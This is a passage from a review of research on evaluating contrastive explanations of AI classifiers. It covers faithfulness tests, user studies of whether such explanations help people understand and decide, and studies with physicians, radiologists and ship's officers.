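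The most useful experiment used artificial data with three informative features and seven noisy mixtures of them. Conti and colleagues compared LIME's explanations with the three informative features and with the classifier's own ranking. When the mixtures contained little noise, the classifier relied on them, so LIME agreed with the classifier much more than with the informative features. LIME would therefore have scored worse in a test against the informative features, even though its explanations were faithful to the classifier.

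At intermediate noise levels, LIME instead agreed more with the informative features than with the classifier, so comparing it with those features overstated its faithfulness to the classifier. The gap closed when LIME sampled closer to the input, which suggests that its linear model had been fitted over too wide an area.

### Faithfulness criteria that disagree

Even tests that measure only faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example with four features and a classifier score of 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three explanations under three established criteria:

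| Importance given to the four features | Error in predicting the single removals (lower is better) | Fall when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Fall when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but the second does better when the third and fourth features are removed together. These two features can substitute for each other, so removing either one barely changes the score, while removing both lowers it by 19.

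Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these criteria is wrong. A list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on them, that they are enough to produce it, or that the numbers predict the effect of each removal. Faithfulness requires the intended claim to be accurate but doesn't specify which claim is intended. They reconstruct eight criteria in a common form, all of which use the score of the predicted class. Replacing that score with the margin would make each criterion a contrastive test, but the eight would still give conflicting results.

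American lenders must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using a form of Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the model's inputs. In their example, the reference was a much stronger applicant. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference who only just qualified, because the applicant wants to know why the bank said no rather than yes.

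The method can also leave out an important reason. Suppose that a short credit history and high card balances together add 4 points of risk but add nothing separately, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give each of the first two features 2 of the 4 points, so a letter with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But lowering the card balances alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. The letter correctly reports the largest shares of the points, but it is misleading about which single change would reduce the risk most.

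### Strange inputs and built-in advantages

A well-known flaw of deletion tests is that a picture with thousands of blanked pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may lose confidence because the picture is strange rather than because the pixels were evidence. Retraining the network on pictures with the pixels removed avoids this problem, but the test then applies to a different classifier, and Dembinsky and colleagues note that retraining can change the network in uncontrolled ways.

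Blank patches affect a contrastive test somewhat less, because the margin between "cello" and "violin" stays the same if the patches lower both logits equally. The score used by Xie and colleagues is more affected, since it falls whenever "cello" loses probability to any other class.

The other objection is that a contrastive metric favours methods designed around the same contrast. Xie and colleagues tested each class against the rest of its cluster, which is the comparison their second stage makes. The one-stage heatmaps also compared "cello" with the guitars, so their comparison differed from the one tested. Dembinsky and colleagues raise a similar worry about counterfactual methods that optimise the metrics later used to judge them.

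Xie and colleagues could reply that a test of discriminating evidence has to measure discrimination, and that ordinary heatmaps should score worse on it. Calling the comparison rigged for that reason would be unfair.

Comparing contrastive methods that all use the same foil would be fairer, but neither Xie and colleagues nor Williamson and colleagues did this across different families of methods.

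### Classifiers with a known answer

Neither objection applies if the correct explanation is known before anyone chooses an explanation method. The simplest case is a classifier whose formula is public, like the flu program. The correct contrast between flu and pneumonia is zero for the fever, zero for the cough and 1.10 for the missing sputum, and a method that uses only the program's outputs should recover those numbers. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues ran this kind of check by treating a naive Bayes classifier as a black box. Dembinsky and colleagues found only 12 publications that propose checks against transparent models, compared with 119 that propose checks against datasets with known or annotated answers.

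A dataset alone isn't enough, because the classifier may rely on something else, as it did with the artificial data of Conti and colleagues. For images, researchers could train a network on three classes of drawing: circles with a red stripe, circles with a blue stripe, and squares with a red stripe. The right explanation is the stripe for the first class against the second, and the outline for the first against the third. A heatmap that ignores the foil must get at least one of these wrong, and a random one usually will too.

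Recolouring the stripe turns a drawing of the first class into an ordinary drawing of the second, so the researchers can confirm that the network uses the stripe by testing it only on ordinary drawings. They can then score each method by how much of its heatmap falls on the stripe, which doesn't depend on any method's formula. A method that scores well could still fail on photographs of beagles and foxhounds, where a network may combine hundreds of weak cues and nobody knows the correct explanation.

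## Do contrastive explanations help people understand and decide?

An explanation can correctly identify the red stripe and still not help the reader. Researchers have tested usefulness by asking people which explanations they prefer, checking what they understand about the classifier, and measuring how well they make decisions. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good result on the others, because people can like an explanation without learning anything from it.

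### Does a foil change the evidence?

A contrastive explanation can hardly help anyone if asking "why a surgeon rather than a physician?" brings out the same evidence as asking "why a surgeon?". Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, using 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. Three people marked the words in each biography that explained the person's occupation. Three people also marked the words that explained why the person had that occupation rather than another medical one, called the foil.

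People marked about eight words when the question had no foil and four when it had one. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only when the question had no foil. A medical degree is evidence that someone is a surgeon, but it doesn't distinguish surgeons from physicians, who also have one.

Eberle and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people don't necessarily explain things contrastively, because the words people marked agreed about as well between the two questions as within each. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Between the two questions, kappa ranged from 0.40 for physicians, whose biographies have few words that give away the occupation, to 0.73 for dentists.

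Kappa can be in this range even when the evidence changes a lot. Suppose a biography has 60 words, and people mark eight of them without a foil but only four of those eight with one. Kappa is still 0.63, mostly because the two sets agree on the 52 words that nobody marked. When the question included a foil, the instructions also told people to leave out words that pointed to the other occupation. The experiment therefore shows that people can give contrastive evidence when asked, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

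Eberle and colleagues made the same comparison for nine language models that they trained to classify the biographies. They scored each word by its share of the predicted class's logit and, separately, by its share of that logit's margin over a foil class. In their worked example, the foil was the class the model ranked second. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88 to 0.93 for three sizes of RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2, and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5.

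The models' contrastive explanations matched the words people had marked no better than the ordinary ones did. Kappa differed by at most 0.06 in most cases. But this comparison kept only as many of the model's top words as people had marked, so it couldn't show whether the contrast made the model's explanation more focused.

For RoBERTa, contrastive and non-contrastive explanations differed more when the top two classes had similar probabilities (correlations of 0.60 to 0.73 between the probability gap and the similarity of the explanations). For film reviews, which had only two classes (positive and negative), the explanations were almost identical, as the arithmetic of log-odds would suggest. Studies that use two classes, or classes that are easy to tell apart, will therefore tend to find that contrast makes no difference.

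### Matching heatmaps to labels

Xie and colleagues tested whether people could tell which evidence a network used for each of two easily confused classes. They showed people a picture with two heatmaps and two labels, such as "ambulance" and "police van", and asked them to match the labels to the heatmaps. The participants were 60 postgraduates on a machine-learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of heatmap: separate heatmaps; SCOUT-style heatmaps, which multiply one class's map by the inverse of the other's; or the two-stage heatmaps that contrast classes within a cluster.

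Xie and colleagues gave participants practice examples with the correct answers, then tested them on new pictures of the same two classes. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| | Separate | SCOUT-style | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduates' accuracy | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Postgraduates' confidence | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Undergraduates' accuracy | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
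| Undergraduates' confidence | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, since there are only two ways to match two labels with two heatmaps. Participants with separate heatmaps did slightly worse than that, even after practice. Participants with two-stage heatmaps did far better. For the ambulance, for example, only one of the two heatmaps highlighted a red cross.

With SCOUT-style heatmaps, both groups' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but their confidence was at least one point higher than with separate heatmaps.

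The postgraduates whom Xie and colleagues call experts were experts in machine learning. They had trained image classifiers but had no special knowledge of ambulances or cellos, so their higher scores don't show how well a radiologist would do with a heatmap of an X-ray.

Participants could also do well on the task by learning any consistent difference between the two heatmaps. If a program always highlighted the top left corner for "ambulance" and the bottom right for "police van", people who had learned this pattern would get a perfect score without knowing anything about the network. This is less of a worry for the two-stage heatmaps, because deleting the pixels they highlighted did affect the network's choice in the deletion tests. But participants never had to predict the network's label for a new picture, which would have tested their understanding more directly.

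### Ten practitioners and the weight of evidence

Numerical explanations cause other difficulties. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues asked ten machine-learning practitioners with one to 20 years of experience to think aloud while they used the weight of evidence to answer questions about the news classifier. On a scale from 0 to 7, the participants rated their familiarity with log-odds at 3.2 on average and with the weight of evidence at 0.9, so they began with a tutorial of about 40 minutes.

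Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities, which took up a third of their time in the tutorial. Most ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. This is awkward for a method that shows the prior separately because people tend to neglect it. Participants still correctly answered later questions in which the priors mattered. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that participants may have picked up the information indirectly from the class probabilities on the screen.

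Some participants confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. The mistake is easy to make because a feature's absence can have a positive weight, as the absence of sputum does for the flu patient.

With explanations that rule out classes in rounds, seven participants accurately explained why the classifier had rejected particular groups of classes. One said that without this breakdown, they wouldn't have thought of a certain group of features as separating two of the classes. Some of the more experienced participants distrusted the automatic grouping of classes.

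These interviews are good evidence about where people get confused but weaker evidence that the method works, because all ten participants used the same tool and none answered the questions with LIME or SHAP for comparison. The sessions also averaged 1.7 hours, which is more training and attention than a busy doctor is likely to give a diagnostic program.

### Decisions with the AI and without it

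An explanation might improve people's decisions while the AI is helping, or teach them something they can use afterwards. The experiment in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* measured both. Each of its 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for five fictional people without help, then for 14 more with whatever help their group received, and then for another five without help. Skill was measured by the score on the last five decisions, adjusted for the score on the first five.

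One group had no AI at any stage. The other four groups saw the same AI's recommendations with different explanations. The AI was right in 10 of the 14 cases.

| Explanation | Score on the final test | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| Support for the recommendation only | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Contrast with a predicted human choice | 0.47 | 0.58 |
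| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The main result is the difference between 0.47 and 0.39, which is 0.4 of an extra correct answer on a five-question test. The effect size is 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60, p = 0.02 after correction for multiple comparisons). The gain is modest, but it came from changing only the explanation.

Compared with having no AI, the predicted foil had an effect of 0.65 standard deviations. That figure may be too high because Buçinca and colleagues removed participants who scored below 20% during the middle stage, but only from the groups with an AI. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation doesn't have this problem, since the rule applied to both groups.

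Contrasting the recommendation with the participant's own answer gave no significant advantage over the supporting explanation (0.16 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.40), even though that answer should be the ideal foil. This may be because participants in this group who had already agreed with the AI got a supporting explanation instead, so the group saw fewer contrasts. The predicted foil didn't do significantly better than the participant's own answer.

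Contrastive explanations did not improve decisions made with the AI's help. Accuracy was 0.58 with supporting explanations, 0.56 with the predicted foil and 0.57 with the participant's own answer as the foil. All three were well above the 0.31 for people without an AI and well below the 0.71 for the AI alone.

Contrastive explanations didn't protect people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice chose the right exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without an AI. Buçinca and colleagues point out that the predicted foil was also wrong in these cases, so the explanation gave reasons for choosing one wrong exercise over another. Using the classifier's runner-up as the foil might work better, because the runner-up is often right when the first choice is wrong, but the experiment didn't test this.

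Across the groups with an AI, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned, and enjoyment had a very weak negative correlation with learning (−0.09). People who saw the predicted foil felt freer in their choices than those who saw supporting explanations, but not more competent. The predicted foil worked better for people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking (0.52 on the final test) than for those who scored low (0.42).

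The participants were crowdworkers who did a single task in one sitting, and nobody tested them again. Facts such as "pilates improves flexibility" are also easy to apply to new cases. Buçinca and colleagues expect people to learn less in tasks such as hiring, which have fewer such facts.

### What people prefer

Most of the evidence suggests that people prefer contrastive explanations, especially when a prediction surprises them. In *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) asked 83 people to imagine running a childcare centre or working in sales for a telephone company. In each case, participants guessed the outcome, saw a decision tree's prediction and compared two explanations of it.

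The basic explanation listed the conditions the tree had used. The other explanation first stated what a reader might have expected, then listed the same conditions. For example, it said that children who already have good childcare usually go on the waiting list, then listed the circumstances that had led the tree to give this child priority.

In the childcare cases, participants preferred the contrastive explanation 112 times and the basic one 45 times. In the telephone cases, they preferred the contrastive explanation 117 times and the basic one 78 times. The preference in those cases was clear only when the prediction differed from the participant's guess, which fits Miller's argument that people ask for explanations when something surprises them.

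For childcare, participants also rated the contrastive explanation higher for helping them understand the AI's reasoning (3.61 against 3.02 out of 5) and said they were more willing to act on the prediction (3.56 against 3.23). Neither difference was significant for the telephone company. Maruf and colleagues didn't check whether participants understood the tree, and being more willing to act on a prediction helps only if the prediction is right.

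In their second study, 89 people saw the records of three patients and a prediction of each patient's risk of heart disease. For each patient, participants had one of three goals: to understand the prediction, change it or keep it. They then chose at least three of six follow-up questions. "Which changes would give a different prediction?" ranked first for understanding and changing the prediction, and second for keeping it. "Why wasn't I given a different prediction?" ranked third for understanding it, fourth for changing it and last for keeping it.

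These rankings favour counterfactuals over discriminating evidence, but an answer may not help people in the way they expected when they chose the question. When the goal was to change the prediction, participants rated the counterfactual answer more useful than the basic explanation (6.27 against 5.12 out of 7). When the goal was to understand the prediction, they rated none of the explanations significantly more useful than another. Each goal was paired with a different patient, so the patients' records may also have affected the ratings.

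Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2021), in *Are Contrastive Explanations Useful?*, measured satisfaction and performance on the same task. Their "contrastive explanations" are counterfactuals. Crowdworkers saw loan applications that a neural network had rejected and tried to get them accepted with the smallest possible changes.

Participants rated three counterfactuals as more satisfying (4.27 or 4.34 out of 5, depending on the program that generated them) than no explanation (3.47). But their changes did not succeed more often with the counterfactuals (63% or 67% of the time) than with no explanation (67%). With feature scores from LIME and SHAP, their changes succeeded 63% to 65% of the time. The groups were small, so a true difference of 20 percentage points could have gone undetected.

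About 40% of the attempts by people who had a counterfactual failed to reverse the decision, even though copying a single counterfactual would have been enough. People without an explanation already knew that a higher income helps, but not how much higher it had to be. Counterfactuals did help with the amount, as the changes people made with them ended closer to the network's threshold, which was part of the task.

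*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, February 2026) found a similar split, but for software agents rather than classifiers. It extended a method for explaining programs that choose actions based on beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent that wants coffee from a staff kitchen picks up its own access card. The full answer to "why did you do that?" has six parts, including that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has two parts: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

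Winikoff tested preference and effectiveness separately. He found some evidence that people preferred contrastive explanations, and some evidence that these explanations led to more trust, a stronger feeling of understanding and more confidence that the agent was right. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. Contrastive explanations may therefore have had an advantage partly because they replaced full ones.

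### Separating contrast from length

None of these experiments deliberately compares a contrastive explanation with a supporting one of the same length. In Winikoff's study, the contrastive answers were shorter, so people may have liked them just because there was less to read. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment has the same problem, because its contrastive explanations mention only the features that differ between two exercises.

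The random foil partly controls for brevity, because explanations with a random foil also left out whatever the two exercises had in common. People who saw these explanations scored only 0.02 higher on the final test than people who saw supporting explanations. People who saw explanations with a predicted foil scored another 0.06 higher. This suggests that a sensible foil matters more than brevity, but the evidence is weak. The 0.06 difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and a random exercise may differ from the recommended one in more ways, which would make the explanation longer.

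In Maruf and colleagues' first study, the contrastive explanations were longer than the basic ones, averaging 60 words versus 29, so participants may have preferred them for their extra detail. Length can't be the whole reason, though. One kind of longer explanation said only that a feature had unexpectedly made no difference, without mentioning another outcome. In the telephone cases, participants preferred it less often than the basic explanation (14 times versus 20).

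The matching study comes closest to a fair comparison, because every participant had two heatmaps to match with two labels. But participants with two-stage heatmaps also saw a map for the whole cluster, and two-stage heatmaps tend to highlight a smaller area. Forrest and colleagues compared counterfactuals with bar charts and tables of feature scores, which differ from counterfactuals in so many ways that length is not the main concern.

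A better test would fix the length of the explanations in advance. One group could learn only that the flu patient has a fever, the strongest support for flu, and another only that the patient has no sputum, the evidence against pneumonia. Both groups would then predict the program's diagnoses for patients who differ from this one in a single finding. Some of these patients would have to differ in fever and others in sputum, because asking about only one finding would favour the group that had read about it.

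## What domain experts can judge, and whether they can act on the explanation

A crowdworker who reads that the flu patient has no sputum can use this to predict the program's diagnoses for other patients. A doctor can also judge whether missing sputum is good medical evidence against pneumonia. Some kinds of pneumonia cause a dry cough, so a doctor may think the program gives this evidence too much weight.

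Experts also notice when an explanation leaves out a decisive finding. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) quotes a study that checked whether explanations contained all the evidence that clinicians had called significant. The study did not count extra evidence against an explanation, so one that listed the entire patient record would have passed.

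Experts can also judge what to check next. The 11 physicians interviewed for *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) stressed that the questions in a case analysis should follow logically from the evidence so far. Fraud analysts interviewed for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) wanted explanations they could easily check against other data or their team's usual practice.

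But experts can't tell from reading an explanation whether the classifier used the evidence it cites. Suppose the flu program ignored sputum and relied on which clinic had sent the record, because one clinic sees most of the pneumonia patients. An explanation that cited the missing sputum would look just as sensible to a doctor as if the program had used it. A doctor who suspected this could test the program by running the same record under another clinic's name, but interpreting the result wouldn't require medical expertise.

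### Eight epilepsy doctors and three kinds of explanation

*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet et al., 2025) compared supporting and contrastive explanations with eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments. The physicians read ten real cases of people who had briefly lost consciousness. The cause was an epileptic seizure, a faint, or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has psychological causes. No single symptom reliably separates the three, so doctors often combine weak evidence for one diagnosis with reasons for excluding the others.

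A Bayesian network made the predictions from 36 variables, and templates turned the evidence into three kinds of text:

- A supporting explanation gave two findings that made the predicted diagnosis likely.
- A counterfactual explanation gave, for each of the other two diagnoses, changes to the findings that would have led to it.
- An exclusion explanation gave, for each of the other two diagnoses, findings that ruled it out.

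The physicians first wrote down their own diagnosis and reasons. They then rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it was comprehensible, plausible and complete, and whether they would use a similar one with a colleague.

The experts rated the supporting explanations significantly higher than the other two kinds for comprehensibility and plausibility. They found none of the three kinds very complete, and mostly wouldn't have used any of them with a colleague. Yet their own explanations often ruled out other diagnoses. They did this more often than they listed symptoms, but less often than they described the case as typical of its diagnosis.

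The ratings are evidence against these particular exclusion texts, but the comparison was biased towards the supporting ones. If LIME picked a feature that medical experts hadn't listed as relevant to the diagnosis, Liedeker and colleagues replaced it with a less important feature that was on the list. This made the supporting explanations more plausible but less faithful. The supporting explanations were also shorter, at one sentence rather than two. The exclusion template also stated that a diagnosis could "most likely be ruled out", a strong conclusion from two weak findings. A doctor could agree that the findings were evidence against fainting and still reject the sentence.

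The study can't show whether any of the explanations improved decisions, because the physicians didn't give a second diagnosis after reading them. They also needed little help, since all of them had already chosen the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases. In interviews, they asked to know how reliable each prediction was and objected to seeing the same kinds of explanation for simple and ambiguous cases.

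### Medical examples tested on other people

*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) describes its evaluation as "in the medical domain" because it used a small network about lung disease, but the 25 participants worked in computing or engineering rather than medicine. The results cover 21 of them, excluding four who misunderstood the task or rushed through it.

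Their method traces the routes by which evidence travels through a network. An abnormal X-ray, for example, makes "tuberculosis or cancer" more likely, and since the patient doesn't have tuberculosis, lung cancer becomes more likely. The program ranks these routes by their strength:

strength = log (effect on the chosen state / average effect on the other states)

This works much like a weight of evidence when there are only two states, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", but with several diseases the average would hide the runner-up.

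Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand the change in probability. The new method scored 4.10 out of 5, compared with 3.24 for a plain statement of the change and 3.15 for an older method that listed the evidence for and against it. Asked which had helped most, participants chose the new method 27 times, the plain statement 9 times and the older method 5 times. Sevilla and colleagues didn't test the version of their method that they call contrastive. It contrasts a conclusion with what one would have concluded without some of the evidence, rather than with a rival disease.

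The explanations only approximate the network's reasoning. On networks with 5 to 37 variables, the explanations implied probabilities that were wrong by 0.07 to 0.14 on average. A lung specialist reading the text could not have noticed these errors. Sevilla and colleagues recommend a further study with healthcare experts and a realistic network.

Le and colleagues also introduce their work on evidence-based decision support with medical examples, but they recruited laypeople online rather than clinicians. In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 95 others to explain their choices. By design, the classifier was wrong about half of the houses.

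The main experiment had three groups. The first saw the prediction and the evidence about it, the second saw only that evidence, and the third saw only the evidence about all three prices.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence about all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with a wrong prediction | 74% | 54% | 53% |
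| Disagreed with a correct prediction | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score penalises people for being confident when they are wrong and unsure when they are right. The group that saw evidence about all three prices scored significantly better than either of the other groups and took no longer.

The table also shows that hiding the prediction was enough to reduce agreement with wrong predictions from 74% to 54%, and that adding the evidence about the other prices made almost no further difference. The added evidence mainly helped people when the classifier was right, reducing disagreement with it from 41% to 24%.

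Whether this approach is better overall depends on how often the classifier is right. If these percentages stayed the same for a more accurate classifier, and everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right price, people who saw the prediction would give more correct answers once the classifier was right more than about 76% of the time. In practice, this threshold would be lower because some people who reject a wrong prediction choose another wrong answer.

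Doctors might also respond differently. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who made their own judgment first were less likely to use an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

### Decisions by radiologists and ship's officers

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 practicing American radiologists to four groups, each of which diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group had no AI, and the other three each saw output from GPT-4, a 2023 model, in a different format.

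| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | Followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

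GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right one was further down its list of five, but radiologists usually went with the first. This seems to be evidence against showing people the alternatives, but a list of this kind is not a contrastive explanation, because a reason can support the second diagnosis without helping to distinguish it from the first.

The comparison was also uneven, because GPT-4's first answer was right less often when it had to list five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues therefore separately analyzed the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 96% of the time with the list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning. This analysis leaves out the cases where GPT-4 was right in only some formats, so it doesn't prove that the two formats are equally good. But the apparent advantage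 of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better diagnoses rather than better explanations.

Doctors' preferences among explanation formats are a poor guide to how accurately they will diagnose. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 physicians diagnosed simulated cases using decision trees, highlighted text, tables or flowcharts. They trusted and preferred highlighted text, and decision trees took less mental effort, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy.

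In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with kidney specialists and obstetricians, senior clinicians checked the patient data much more thoroughly than junior ones, who tended to rely on the system's summary. An explanation that points to the right thing to check might therefore help junior clinicians more, since senior clinicians may check it anyway.

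*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) tested contrastive explanations with four experienced ship's officers, in route planning rather than classification. Each officer watched four simulated encounters with other ships and accepted or declined the manoeuvre that a collision-avoidance system proposed. The screen compared this manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, which the researchers had chosen.

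The system gives every route a cost, which is the sum of seven terms, such as the risk of collision and the breach of traffic rules. The explanation cites the term f with the largest value of

f(alternative route) − f(proposed route)

Since the costs are added together, the explanation is correct about the term it cites. But it never cites a term on which the alternative is better, so the officer sees only the evidence for the proposal.

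All four officers accepted the proposal in both encounters with a single ship. In an encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four declined it and wanted instead to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that would normally break a traffic rule. None of the seven terms covers an agreement between ships, so the officers had recognised something the system left out. In the last encounter, one officer declined.

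On a scale from 0 to 10, the officers gave the explanations good ratings for usefulness and for showing the system's reasoning. They were less sure that the explanations contained enough information for a decision, and their answers suggested that reading the explanations added to their workload. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative used for comparison themselves. One pointed out that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision, so comparing against a slower route was pointless.

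Jose and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations are effective for supervising such a system. The study can't establish that, because it had four officers and no condition without explanations. It provides better evidence about which alternatives officers want to see.

### Changing the outcome, checking it or overruling it

*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation actionable if people can use it to work out how to change the decision. This definition suits a rejected loan applicant. A doctor who reads why a program predicted flu may instead want to order a test or overrule the program. An explanation that helps with one of these three actions can be useless for another.

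The tool by Singh and colleagues has seven questions about whether the information is clear, gives the reasons for the decision, is relevant to the person, is socially appropriate, helps correct misunderstandings, suggests at least one feasible action, and breaks that action into steps. Correcting a misunderstanding is a way of overruling the program. None of the questions is about whether the explanation suggests a further test.

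The tool was tested on 165 crowdworkers, using scenarios about loans and about employees who might resign. Each explanation described a typical case, a counterfactual, or a counterfactual with steps for achieving it. One group saw pairs of explanations and picked the more actionable one, without being given a definition of "actionable". This group favoured counterfactuals with steps over plain counterfactuals, and plain counterfactuals over typical cases.

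The other group rated the explanations with the tool, and the results broadly agreed. For both loans and employees, the version with steps scored significantly higher than the plain counterfactual for breaking an action into steps, but not for suggesting a feasible action. People can apparently work out what to do from a counterfactual without being told how. Singh and colleagues stress that they measured only perceived actionability, since no participant was seeking a real loan.

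People can make some changes only indirectly. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks*, give the example of heartburn. Less stomach acid would prevent it, but people can't simply decide to have less. They can choose to eat a banana instead of fried chicken, which affects heartburn less directly.

They calculate such effects with a causal Bayesian network, in which arrows run from causes to effects. This can give a different answer from ordinary statistics, as in their example of an eye disease. A treatment cures 99% of patients, who would otherwise go blind. The other 1% have a rare condition that reverses the effect, so they go blind if treated and recover if not. A patient chosen at random has only a 1% chance of recovering without treatment. But a patient who has already gone blind after treatment must have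 the rare condition, and would certainly have recovered without the treatment.

Butz and colleagues asked people to choose the more useful of two counterfactuals in 13 questions about heartburn, car accidents and loans. They recruited mainly through social media, a university and an IT company, and kept 49 of 54 questionnaires. Participants chose the more actionable answer 402 times out of 637 (63%). The preference was strongest for heartburn (70%) and could have been due to chance for loans (57%). Participants chose an indirect cause that people could control over a direct cause that they couldn't 60% of the time.

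Participants agreed with the researchers about which answer was more actionable in only 396 of 637 responses. A program's designers therefore can't reliably decide which changes a user could make.

The doctor can act on the explanation by checking whether the flu patient really has no sputum, although adding sputum wouldn't treat the patient. If the record is wrong, the program's probability of pneumonia rises from 0.10 to 0.70. An explanation that cited only the fever and the cough would lead the doctor to recheck the patient's temperature, which can't distinguish flu from pneumonia.

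The doctor could also order a chest X-ray. Suppose it shows a shadow in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of the others (these numbers are invented). A shadow would raise the probability of pneumonia to 0.66, and a clear X-ray would lower it to 0.01. The explanation helps the doctor choose this test by showing that the diagnosis depends on something an X-ray can detect.

Sometimes the most useful check is to look at the evidence again. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, clinicians re-watched the segments that an AI had marked as high-risk and compared its prediction with their own assessment, much as they would with a colleague's opinion.

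A doctor needs different information to overrule the program. The doctor may know that pneumonia is unusually common that month, so the program's prior is wrong, or that the program has no data on a recent operation. Someone who maintains the program can correct a mislabelled training example. Neither needs the explanation to identify a change that the patient could make.

### Radioactive sources and faulty steel

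The contrast between the top two classes matters most when they call for different actions. Bandstra and colleagues compared iodine-131, a medical isotope, with barium-133, an industrial one. An alarm could therefore come from a hospital patient walking past or from an industrial source in the wrong place. Each spectrum covered just one second, so an operator could measure for longer to see whether the extra iodine peak the explanation highlighted became clearer.

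Bandstra and colleagues intended the explanations to help people judge alarms, but they didn't test them with operators. Instead, they compared the explanations with the known emissions of each isotope. Operators would have to deal with many wrong predictions, since the network identified only 30.9% of the spectra correctly in a deliberately difficult test with 25 categories. It also confused fuel-grade with weapons-grade plutonium, even when the signal was strong. A contrastive explanation would be valuable there, but dangerous if it gave convincing reasons for the wrong grade.

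In factories, too, different faults call for different repairs. In *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues used a classifier that sorts faulty steel plates into seven types, such as scratches, stains and bumps. It was right just over 70% of the time. Their explanations show an engineer the most similar past cases and the proportion the classifier got right, called the local accuracy. If the classifier gives "scratch" a probability of 0.9 but got only four of the ten most similar cases right, the engineer should inspect the plate before changing anything.

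This approach provides the information about reliability that the epilepsy doctors asked for, but it doesn't explain why the plate has a scratch rather than a stain, and it was tested on data rather than on engineers. A contrastive version could use only past cases with the same top two classes and show how often the runner-up was correct.

### A study with separate scores

A study could score correctness, usefulness and actionability separately, using a different source of truth for each:

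| | What the study records | What the answer is checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The weight that the explanation gives each finding | The classifier's own calculations |
| Usefulness | The doctor's diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's output | The confirmed diagnosis |
| Actionability | The next question or test that the doctor asks for | The judgment of a blinded panel, and what the check reveals |

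The classifier's calculations should be open to inspection, so that researchers can check whether an explanation is faithful without asking doctors. Showing doctors a few plausible but deliberately false explanations would reveal how often they accept them. The researchers would have to tell participants about these afterwards.

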